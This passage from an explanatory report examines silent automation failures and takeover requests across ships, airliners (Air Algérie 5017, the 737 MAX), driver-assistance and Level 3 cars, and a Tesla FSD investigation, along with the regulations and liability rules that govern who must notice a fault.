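The officers had learned to trust that alarm. In earlier months the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, and the alarm had usually sounded while the map on the radar screen jumped about. The NTSB thinks that when neither happened, the officers assumed the data were good. It calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from earlier research on cockpits, because the crew relied on the backup alarm and stopped watching the primary indicator. Every hour they read the ship's position off the small screen to plot it on a paper chart, and none of them reported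 noticing the letters beside it. The plotting was not an independent check, because it copied the false position onto paper.

There were other cues, most of them in the last few hours:

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system, gave the ship's true position | The chief officer said he compared it with the GPS and found a difference of about a mile |
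| 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been | He took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it |
| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | He told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | He acknowledged the report and did nothing |
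| 22:20 | The ship veered sharply | He switched to manual steering, five minutes before the grounding |

The chief officer's comparison of the two systems is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The buoy on his radar probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes, so the systems should have differed by many miles an hour or two earlier. The NTSB concludes that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

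The crew had prompts to question the ship's position, but each time they trusted a detailed map that showed the ship on its track. The second officer later explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A depth alarm might have alerted the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port.

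The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training and the design of the equipment. The autopilot received positions from both GPS and Loran-C, but it used only the source the crew had selected and never compared the two. The NTSB recommended adding this comparison and alarms that continue until someone silences them.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a height of −8 feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), and the autothrottle cut engine power as if the aircraft were in the final phase of its approach.

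The autopilot was still following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report explains that the aircraft had too little power to stay on the beam, so the autopilot raised the nose to keep it from sinking below. This kept the aircraft on the right path until it had slowed almost to a stall. Neither system could detect that they were working against each other.

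The crew had several cues, including the false height, low engine power, rising nose and falling speed. But air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. An aircraft that is too high needs little power, so idle engines may at first have looked normal. The first officer was still gaining experience of the route. Lacagnina (2010), in *Automation at Odds*, reports that the captain was instructing him and that a third pilot was there to observe, so three people could have noticed these cues.

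According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*, the altimeter malfunctioned as the aircraft passed 2,000 feet. The crew added power only when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated just below 500 feet. At a typical descent rate of 700 to 1,000 feet per minute, they had about one and a half to two minutes to notice, and then only seconds to recover.

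The pilot James Albright writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could cause this, but reasoned that the cockpit had enough other warnings to alert a crew. The same aircraft had behaved this way on two earlier flights without crashing, which seemed to support Boeing's reasoning. Albright complains that the investigators blamed the design and treated the crew almost as bystanders, but he adds that the crew were in fact bystanders. The two criticisms are compatible, because a design that depends on the crew noticing a problem is weak if it also gives them little to do but watch.

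### Air Algérie 5017: engines that seemed to be at their limit

On the night of 24 July 2014, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers for Air Algérie crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board. The Spanish company Swiftair owned the aircraft and supplied the crew.

The aircraft's autothrottle controlled the engines by their pressure ratio, which is the pressure at the outlet divided by the pressure at the inlet. A higher ratio means more thrust, and the autothrottle kept it below a limit. Early in the cruise the ratio was around 1.92. Ice crystals then probably blocked the inlet sensors. If a blocked sensor reads 10% too low (an invented figure), an engine with a true ratio of 1.73 appears to be running at 1.92. The autothrottle therefore limited the engines' thrust when it was already lower than the readings indicated.

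With too little thrust, the aircraft slowed from about 290 to 200 knots in 5 minutes and 35 seconds, according to the *Point d'information sur l'enquête de l'accident survenu dans la région de Gossi*, which France's BEA issued jointly with Mali's commission of inquiry. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold 31,000 feet until the aircraft stalled.

A loss of one knot every four seconds is easy to miss, and the crew had also been steering around a storm and struggling to reach air traffic control by radio. *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*, a summary of the final report in the online aviation-safety library SKYbrary, lists the signs available to them: the rising nose, unusual movements of the horizontal stabiliser, and the speed pointer, which stood almost vertical by 210 knots. The autothrottle's mode display had also changed to show that holding the selected speed needed more thrust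 than the limit allowed, but it did not show that the limit was based on a false reading. Nobody knows which signs the crew noticed, because the cockpit voice recorder had not been erasing old recordings properly and yielded nothing usable.

The unmistakable warnings came very late. The airframe probably began to shake seven seconds before the stall, and the stick shaker activated three seconds before it. Certification normally requires a warning margin of 7% in speed, or about 14 knots here. That margin would have given the crew roughly 50 seconds at the average rate of speed loss, or roughly 20 seconds at the faster rate near the end.

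Even after the stick shaker activated, the autopilot stayed engaged for about 25 seconds, and its design allowed it to keep raising the nose beyond the stalling angle. When the crew took over, the angle of attack was 25 degrees and the autopilot had trimmed the aircraft nose-up. The aircraft rolled to 140 degrees and pitched to 80 degrees nose-down, while the controls stayed mostly in a nose-up position, which prevented a recovery. The BEA's note, written before the final report, does not establish whether the crew disconnected the autopilot or it disconnected by itself.

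Investigators later recommended that Boeing, by then responsible for the design, study an autopilot that disengages automatically when the aircraft approaches a stall. With such an autopilot, the crew of this flight would have taken control at an angle of attack of about 9 degrees instead of 25. That would have been a much better starting point, but they would still have had only seconds to react.

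The false value was detectable. Comparing the two engines would have revealed the fault only briefly, because it reached the left engine about 55 seconds after the right. But the engines' fan speed does not depend on the iced sensors, and investigators exposed the error by calculating what the pressure ratio should have been at the recorded fan speed. An onboard computer could also monitor the difference, or residual, between the calculated and indicated pressure ratios.

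### What the court blamed Swiftair for

On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and gave it the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. The appeal court had fined Air France and Airbus the same amount each four months earlier. According to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), which carries a Radio France Internationale report, the court found that Swiftair's negligence in training the crew had contributed to the accident "with certainty" and that the crew had been unable to react properly. It rejected the defence's argument that the case took no account of a Spanish decision to drop proceedings over the same crash.

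Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of a victims' association, welcomed the verdict and said Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. The official investigation partly supports Swiftair's defence, since it lists the autopilot's logic and the late stall warning among the contributing factors. But it also gives the court good grounds for its verdict, because it found that the crew did not react to the stick shaker and then made the wrong control inputs, and airlines can train pilots to avoid both errors.

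Training explains the five and a half minutes before that less fully. On 8 June 2014, about six weeks earlier, another Swiftair crew had lost speed in the same way on an MD-83. They noticed, descended and switched on the anti-icing system before the aircraft stalled. However, they were flying by day above the clouds, while the crew in Mali were flying at night and probably in cloud.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated correction

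Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, crashed after a false angle-of-attack reading activated a function called MCAS. All 346 people on board died. Curran, Kennings and Shin explain in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* that MCAS was meant to counter an effect of the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down when the angle of attack exceeded about 17 degrees.

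Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds, where it moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if an accelerometer also measured a high load. After tests revealed problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to that range, raised the movement to 2.5 degrees, and removed the load check. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single false value was therefore enough to activate it, and it could not detect the fault by comparing the two sensors.

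On the Royal Majesty, steering changed the displayed position, so the autopilot could reach its target and settle there. A sensor stuck at a high value does not respond when the nose goes down, so the reading MCAS used stayed high after each correction, and MCAS made another. The pilots trimmed the nose back up and pulled on the control column, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This was competition in Tessier and Dehais's sense. Eventually the stabiliser had moved too far for the elevators, the smaller surfaces that the column controls, to counteract it, and the forces on it became too great for the pilots to turn it back by hand.

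Unlike the crew of the Royal Majesty, these crews knew that something was wrong, because the fault moved their aircraft. The cause remained hidden because Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A crew had to infer from the aircraft's behaviour that some automatic function was acting on a false angle.

Curran and colleagues report that the safety analysis assumed an undistracted pilot could respond to a problem within three seconds. In the FAA's light-aircraft experiment, half the pilots took longer than 3.1 seconds to begin responding to the most violent autopilot failure. The aircraft and the failure were different, so the figure does not apply exactly, but it suggests that three seconds was optimistic for a fault that pilots also had to diagnose.

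### The remedy: MCAS that switches itself off

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide until Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If they differ by less, it uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and the value it last selected. It also acts only once per event, and the pilots can now counteract its full correction with the column. An additional monitor is meant to stop erroneous trim commands.

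Suppose the true angle of attack is 4 degrees and the left sensor sticks at 20. The original MCAS, if it was using the left sensor, would push the nose down. Boeing's revised version would detect the 16-degree difference between the sensors and disengage, which the original could not do.

When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, so it cannot safely continue. This hardly matters for MCAS, because pilots need it only at unusually high angles of attack. A design is fail-passive if, after a fault, it stops acting without a sudden disturbance and leaves control to someone else. This suits MCAS much better than an autopilot, because the crew must take over immediately when an autopilot disengages.

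The gain depends on how often both sensors fail alike. Regulators required a failure of MCAS to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each sensor sticks at a high value once in 100,000 hours, and that one such failure in a hundred has a cause that affects the other sensor in the same way:

- With one sensor, MCAS acts on false data once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the permitted rate.
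- With two, it acts on false data about once in 10 million hours, just at the limit.
- It also disables itself about once in 50,000 hours, because there are now two sensors that can fail.

Curran and colleagues criticise the redesign because both sensors face the same environment and may give the same wrong value. The frozen sensors on the Airbus aircraft at Bilbao and Perpignan show that the concern is realistic. A load check like the one in the high-speed version would have added a different kind of evidence.

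They also object that the new version protects less well against a pilot's own mistake. In their simulation, the original MCAS recovered an aircraft that the pilot had pulled into a stall, but the new one did not, because a single correction was too small. They propose a system that would choose case by case whether to follow the pilot or the automation. Their result comes from a simulator and a scenario they chose, so it doesn't show how often pilots would make this mistake. But it does show a drawback of the new version, which is that automation that gives way to the pilot can't protect against all of the pilot's mistakes.

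### Compared with an announced disengagement

The closest comparison is between Air Algérie 5017 and Air France 447. Both were cruising at night near tropical storms when ice crystals probably blocked pressure sensors. Air France 447's autopilot disconnected almost at once, while Air Algérie 5017's stayed engaged.

| | Air France 447 | Air Algérie 5017 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first false value to the handover | about 2 seconds | about 6 minutes |
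| Speed at the handover | about 275 knots | below 200 knots |
| Angle of attack at the handover | about 2.5° | 25° |
| Start of the stall | more than 45 seconds after the handover | about 20 seconds before it |
| Main control inputs afterwards | nose-up | nose-up |

When the automation disengaged, flight 447 was flying nearly normally and its crew had time to keep it that way, but flight 5017 had already stalled. Bainbridge's warning that automation can hide a fault until it is beyond control fits flight 5017 well. During a silent failure, the automation uses up the speed, height or distance that a person would need to recover.

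Both flights still crashed, however. An early, audible handover gave the crew of flight 447 a chance to recover the aircraft, but they did not. The pilots of flight 5017 might not have coped with an early alert either, given how they responded when the stick shaker activated. The two accidents suggest only that announcing a fault early puts people in a better position to respond, and that how much this helps depends on what they then do.

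In all four silent cases, information that could have exposed the false value was already on board. The Royal Majesty had Loran-C, the Turkish aircraft had a second altimeter, the MD-83 had its fan speeds, and the MAX had another angle-of-attack sensor. The automation either did not compare the sources or did not act on the comparison. With a comparison, the automation could not always have continued, but it could have warned the crew of the failure.

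### Why these accidents cannot yield rates

The silent failures in this group destroyed four airliners and grounded a ship, while the announced disengagement destroyed one airliner. These counts don't show that silent failures are more dangerous, because investigators write long reports about events that end badly, and the danger of a fault also depends on how often it ends well.

Accident files alone are not enough to show whether silent failures or announced disengagements are more likely to lead to a crash. In an invented example, 1,000 silent failures lead to four crashes and 100 announced disengagements lead to one. The files then contain four silent cases for every announced one, but the risk per event is 0.4% for silent failures and 1% for announced disengagements. Other numbers would make silent failures the riskier kind.

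A list of accidents omits flights that had the same faults but landed safely. The BEA says the MD-80 fault had occurred at least twice before, on a Spirit Airlines flight in 2002 and a Swiftair flight in June 2014, and both crews recovered. The Turkish 737 had landed safely twice with the same altimeter fault. Some pilots had also landed a MAX after MCAS activated wrongly, but according to Curran and colleagues, regulators did not hear of it until after the crashes.

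Counting the known events does little to establish the risk. Three cases of the MD-80 fault are known and one ended in a crash, which is a rate of one in three, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. That interval also assumes a fair sample, which these cases are not, because a crash always comes to light and a recovery may not. Silent failures are especially easy to undercount. The crew know when an autopilot disconnects and can report it, but they may have nothing to report if a sensor gives a false value for two minutes and then recovers.

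Hindsight also distorts judgments of the cues. Investigators of the Royal Majesty knew where the ship had ended up, so every unexplained light looked like a sign that it was near Nantucket. Officers on uneventful voyages also see odd lights and fail to spot buoys, but nobody records how often. Without that figure, no one can say how strong a warning each cue was that night.

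## In an automated car, who has to notice the fault?

In all of these accidents, the crew had to notice what the automation had failed to detect. For cars, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International assigns that duty explicitly. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Self-diagnosis distinguishes Level 3 from Level 2, where the driver must notice when the system is failing. A Level 3 system must detect its own limits and prompt the driver to take over.

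### The duties at Level 2 and Level 3

The current edition of SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), separates controlling the car's movement from watching the road and responding to events. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed. The driver watches the road, supervises the system and steps in whenever necessary, with or without a warning. A Level 3 system does both itself, but only in conditions its manufacturer has specified, such as slow traffic on a motorway.

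| Duty | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and controlling speed | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver | System |
| Noticing that the system has failed or reached its limits | Driver | System, which must request a takeover in time |
| Noticing an evident fault elsewhere in the car | Driver | User |
| Driving between the request and the takeover | Driver, at once | System, for at least several seconds |

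The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may look away from the road but may not fall asleep. J3016 requires them to be "receptive", which means able to reliably turn their attention to a signal, as people can when a phone rings even if they weren't watching it.

A Level 3 user is still responsible for noticing some failures. A fault in another part of the car may affect its driving without the automated system detecting it. J3016 gives the example of a broken tie rod, a link between the steering gear and a front wheel. The user would feel the car pull or shake, and must then take over even if no request comes. This is reasonable for a violent failure, since pilots in the FAA simulator reacted to such failures within seconds. A slow puncture is harder to recognize, because someone absorbed in a film has to decide whether an odd vibration comes from the car or the road, and the system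 may mask the pull by steering against it.

The levels describe how duties are divided between the driver and the car, not how good the technology is. Even if a Level 2 car is excellent at diagnosing its own faults, its driver must still watch the road as if it couldn't diagnose any. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), one aim of the 2021 edition was to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. The driver's duty also gets harder as a Level 2 car improves, because a driver who rarely sees a failure has little reason to expect one.

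The best-known disputes about this duty concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla classifies as Level 2. In 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) objected to a feature that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on. Level 2 leaves the driver to monitor the car, which is hard to do when drowsy. Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, wrote to Tesla that implying the car can drive safely without continuous monitoring contradicts Level 2.

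### UN Regulation 157, step by step

United Nations Regulation 157 sets out the steps a car must follow when it asks the driver to take over from one kind of Level 3 system, the automated lane keeping system. These systems keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

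1. *Detection.* While it is driving, the system must manage all situations, including failures, according to the introduction to the regulation in a copy hosted by MarkLines. It therefore has to recognise both its own faults and the end of the conditions it can handle. It must also check that the driver is still available to take over.
2. *Transition demand.* The system tells the driver to take over. If the driver was using one of the car's own screens for something else, the car must shut off that content immediately.
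3. *Waiting.* The system keeps driving while the driver looks up and works out what is happening. The driver can override it at any time.
4. *Minimal risk manoeuvre.* If the driver does not respond appropriately, the car must be able to come to a stop by itself.

The rule about screens resembles the stronger alert in the Toulouse robot experiment, which replaced the image the operator was concentrating on. The rule does not help when the driver is looking at a phone or a book.

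The autopilot on Air France 447 disengaged without waiting for the pilots to take over. A car that follows Regulation 157 prompts the driver to take over, but keeps driving until the driver does or the car has stopped.

Waiting uses up road. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a page in a database of vehicle regulations, records an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h from January 2023. At that speed a car covers 36.1 metres per second. Suppose it waits 10 seconds, which Walch and colleagues considered adequate for most takeovers, and then brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared. The distance it covers is

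*d* = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 361 + 217 = 578 metres

where *v* is the speed, *t* the waiting time and *a* the deceleration. For the first 361 metres the car has to cope with whatever happens, including the fault that made it ask. A lane keeping system that has lost its only view of the road cannot do this. The sequence works only if the car detects trouble early or has something left to drive with.

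A takeover request is also too slow for a sudden emergency. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, the regulation sets the minimum following distance as speed multiplied by a time gap. An illustrative gap of two seconds gives 72 metres at 130 km/h. Two seconds is less than the average takeover time in the experiments, so if the vehicle in front stops abruptly, the system has to brake by itself.

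Stopping is also not always the safest way to end the sequence. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on when the crashes happened. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars stopped because of a fault. These were not Regulation 157 systems, but a car that stops in its lane because nobody responded creates the same obstacle. The amendment that raised the speed limit also added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car that can change lanes could in principle reach the hard shoulder before it stops.

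### Few Level 3 cars, and more rules for them

Level 3 cars are still rare. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, a 2026 article in a magazine for truck drivers, names Mercedes's Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system available to consumers in the United States. California and Nevada allow it on certain roads. In every other car an American could buy then, the driver had to notice the system's failures.

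China published its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), manufacturers will have to set up safety-assurance processes and meet requirements on how the car responds to hazards and interacts with the driver. Third-party organisations will run confirmatory tests.

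UN Regulation 157 may become one of two routes to approval for lane keeping systems. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt systems already approved under a general regulation on automated driving systems.

Europe's most contested decision of 2026 concerns Tesla's FSD, a Level 2 system. A separate UN regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which help the driver without fully taking over, so the driver stays responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD provisional approval in April. Digital Trends reports that Germany backed EU-wide approval in October and that a vote could follow in December at the earliest. Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the product in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

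A more modest name may help drivers understand that they have to watch the road, but they can't tell from the name when the cameras have stopped detecting the road. The Dutch approval file could show how RDW assessed this problem, but Popa reports that the file is sealed.

### Tesla's "degradation detection"

The largest public investigation of a car's self-diagnosis is NHTSA's inquiry into whether Teslas can detect when their cameras no longer see well enough. The agency began it in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), that is the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall.

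The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It defines the suspected defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A car that does not detect fog gives the driver no warning of the fault, and a warning at the last moment comes too late to be of use.

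Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Both failures may have the same cause, because FSD relies only on cameras to view the road. In dense fog, the camera image may show no car, and software that has only this image must determine whether the road is empty or the fog is hiding a car.

Until mid-2021 Tesla also used radar, which could have provided a check on the cameras. The company developed its degradation detection when it began to remove the radar. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, quotes messages in which Elon Musk told him that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Musk concluded that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. His argument is about which sensors are best for driving. A radar too coarse to steer by might still reveal that the cameras had missed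 a large object, but it would also cause many false alarms if it often disagreed with cameras that were working properly.

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis that radar detects situations cameras miss. That may be right, but Electrek based this only on the title and NHTSA's description.

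#### The update and the missing chime

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after it submitted a report on it. When NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation, it wrote that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because those three crashes might still have happened and Tesla expected no effect on the other six.

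The number nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for fog and glare without a full count and the distance the cars drove in those conditions.

In the July letter, NHTSA also asks for the studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and remove the chime. Drivers in the takeover experiments gained 1.4 seconds from a sound or vibration, and a car at 100 km/h travels 39 metres in that time. A Tesla owner on a daily commute might miss a silent yellow message altogether.

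NHTSA asks Tesla to break the sequence of events into the intervals between five moments: an obstruction to visibility comes into view, the system recognises it, decides whether to stay on, alerts the driver, and disengages. Starting with the obstruction to visibility, rather than with an obstacle in the road, matters because the driver needs time to take over. Suppose fog limits the view to 100 metres and the car is travelling at 100 km/h. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 48 metres. The car covers the remaining 52 metres in 1.9 seconds, less than the average takeover time in the experiments. An alert given only when an obstacle appears therefore comes too late, even if the software needs no time. The system could alert the driver to the fog well before there is anything to hit.

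Tesla's answers to other requests would provide numbers for the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. NHTSA asks how often two versions of the detection software were right, how often they missed a fault, and how often they raised a false alarm. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Finally, it asks for a description of the conditions that the system cannot recognise, though Tesla can describe only those it has already discovered by other means.

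#### Tesla's reply, and the state of the case

Tesla's public answer relies on the driver's Level 2 duty to supervise the car. When NHTSA complained in 2024 about social media posts that presented FSD as a robotaxi, Tesla replied that its owner's manual and other materials tell drivers the car is not autonomous and they must remain vigilant, according to World Auto Forum's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*.

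This is correct as an account of who must watch the road. Drivers can also see fog for themselves, but they cannot see how well the cameras work in it, and low sun that blinds a camera may hardly bother a driver behind a sun visor. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

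The company's advertising weakens its reply. The July letter asks whether each of 15 statements by Tesla or Musk implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has a reason to keep trusting the car when visibility drops.

Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire answer, so no public version exists. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

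Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the radar document, the nine crashes, the driver alerts and the needless braking. Digital Trends, writing after 13 October 2026, still described the investigation as under way and listed no recall.

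A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car, Digital Trends reported. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they have not confirmed this. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A Level 2 car depends on the driver and the system monitoring each other, and either can fail without the other detecting it.

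### The Xiaomi SU7 crash as arithmetic

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in eastern China, and three people died. The car had been driving at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on. According to Xiaomi, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took control one second later, and the car hit the barrier within about three seconds at roughly 97 km/h.

The distance available after the warning was about 89 metres, assuming the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h over three seconds. Its average speed would then have been 106.5 km/h, or 29.6 metres per second.

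The distance needed to stop has two parts, the distance the car covers before the driver brakes and the braking distance. At 116 km/h a car covers 32.2 metres per second. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, which assumes good tyres on a dry road, the braking distance is

32.2² / (2 × 8) = 65 metres

The total depends on how soon the driver brakes fully. The last column assumes that the car does not slow down before then.

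| Time until full braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the barrier after 89 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 97 m | about 40 km/h |
| 2.7 seconds (mean takeover time in the experiments) | 152 m | about 114 km/h |
| 7 seconds | 290 m | 116 km/h |

A driver who braked as hard as possible after one second would still have hit the barrier, but at about 40 km/h instead of 97, with roughly a sixth of the energy. An average driver in the experiments would barely have touched the brake before the impact.

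The result depends heavily on the timing, which is known only to within about a second. If the impact came four seconds after the warning, the car covered about 118 metres, and full braking after one second would have stopped it in time. The average driver would still have hit the barrier at more than 80 km/h.

The SU7's driver took control much sooner than the average participant in an experiment, so a slow takeover does not explain the crash. The car lost only 19 km/h before the impact, which corresponds to less than a quarter of full braking. A person who has just looked up has to decide whether to brake or steer, and what to steer around. A driver who needs 7 seconds before braking fully would have needed the warning 290 metres before the barrier, or 9 seconds at 116 km/h.

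Because this was a driver-assistance system, the driver was always responsible for watching for the barrier and had no right to rely on the warning. At Level 3, the same warning would have breached the system's requirements because it left almost no time to respond.

### Who is liable before and after a takeover request

Whoever has to notice a fault is also likely to be held responsible for missing it, but courts do not always divide responsibility as J3016 does. A driver's duty to supervise does not protect the manufacturer from every claim. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. The verdict cost the company about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld it in February 2026, Digital Trends reports.

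At Level 3, responsibility has to move during the journey, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out when. The Act counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, which excludes Level 2. A company, often the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person who could take the controls is the "user-in-charge", who has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the car's condition.

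A takeover request does not end this immunity at once. It starts a "transition period", during which the car must go on driving safely. Suppose the period lasts 10 seconds (an invented figure) and the car crashes in one of three ways:

| What happens after the request | Can the user be prosecuted for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car, still driving itself, crashes after 6 seconds | No |
| The user takes over after 4 seconds and crashes after 6 | Yes, as an ordinary driver |
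| The user never responds, and the car crashes after 12 seconds | Yes, because the immunity ended with the period |

Under this rule, a user who takes the wheel early loses their immunity, while one who waits keeps it until the period runs out. This may do little harm, since drivers given more time tend to take over more slowly but better, and few people think about immunity in an emergency. But it could penalise a user who saw the danger and tried to help. A court would have to judge that user against the standard of a careful and competent driver, and should take account of how little time the car had left them.

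The Act also differs from J3016 on faults for which the car issues no takeover request. J3016 expects a Level 3 user to respond to an evident failure, such as a broken tie rod, even without a request. Under the Act, users lose immunity only after a request or when they take control, so a user who misjudged a vibration would apparently remain immune.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victims of an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims do not first have to prove that a sensor or the software was defective. If a user sleeps through a takeover request and the car hits someone while bringing itself to a stop, the user could be prosecuted, and the insurer could still have to pay because the car was driving itself.

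British courts have not yet tested these rules. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. Much will depend on the records, because one second can decide whether a person was a driver or a passenger.

Where no such rule exists, who had control at the moment of impact is a poor guide to responsibility. The SU7's driver had taken over only about two seconds before the car hit the barrier. For EA26002, NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. At 116 km/h, a car travels 483 metres in that time.

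## What does it cost when a system hands back control too often?

After enough false alarms, people may ignore takeover requests or respond to them more slowly. They may also override the check or stop using the automation, which means losing its help even when the data are good. The threshold formula leaves this out because it assigns the same harm to every needless handover, however many came before.

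Suppose a system provides a benefit *b* per hour of use, and people use it for a share *u* of the time. The total benefit is *u b*. If a stricter self-check makes each hour of use 5% better but lowers use from 90% to 70%, the total falls from 0.9 *b* to 0.735 *b*, a loss of 18%. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened with an early automatic insulin pump.

### How an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

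People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a pump supplies insulin and an algorithm sets the dose using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body. If the sensor reads falsely high, the system can deliver too much insulin and lower glucose to a dangerous level.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G became the first commercial system of this kind in 2017, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. In automatic mode, it adjusted the background ("basal") insulin every five minutes, but users still entered the carbohydrates in each meal. They also had to check the sensor by pricking a finger and measuring the glucose in a drop of blood. *Current Diabetes Technology* reports that users had to do this every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them.

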